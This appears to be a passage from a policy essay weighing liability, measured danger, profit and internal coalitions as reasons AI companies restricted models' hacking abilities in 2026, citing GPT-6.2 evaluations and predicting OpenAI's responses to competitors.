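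Liability and rising risk are hard to separate as explanations in 2026 because the same incidents made the models look dangerous and led to investigations. GPT-6.2 gives the risk explanation some support, since OpenAI's own test showed greater hacking ability and the company tightened its limits. Other measurements were less clear, so a company responding to measured danger would still have to decide which measurement to follow. Mowshowitz notes that Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, while the British government's AI Security Institute placed the new model at the frontier.

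A coalition between safety and commercial staff would differ from all four because it should produce restraint that neither group could have won alone and that weakens if either changes its mind. None of the cases here clearly fits this pattern. The commercial motive was apparently enough for DeepMind and the moral one for MIRI, while Meta's commercial interest lay first in releasing its work and later in withholding it.

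The explanations also predict different responses from OpenAI if a competitor starts selling equally good hacking help to anyone who pays. If OpenAI is motivated by profit, it should loosen its limits within a few months to win back customers. If it fears liability, it should keep them until a court or a new law makes the legal risk acceptable, however many customers leave. If it is responding to danger, it should relax them for the abilities that attackers can now buy elsewhere and keep them for those that only its own model has.
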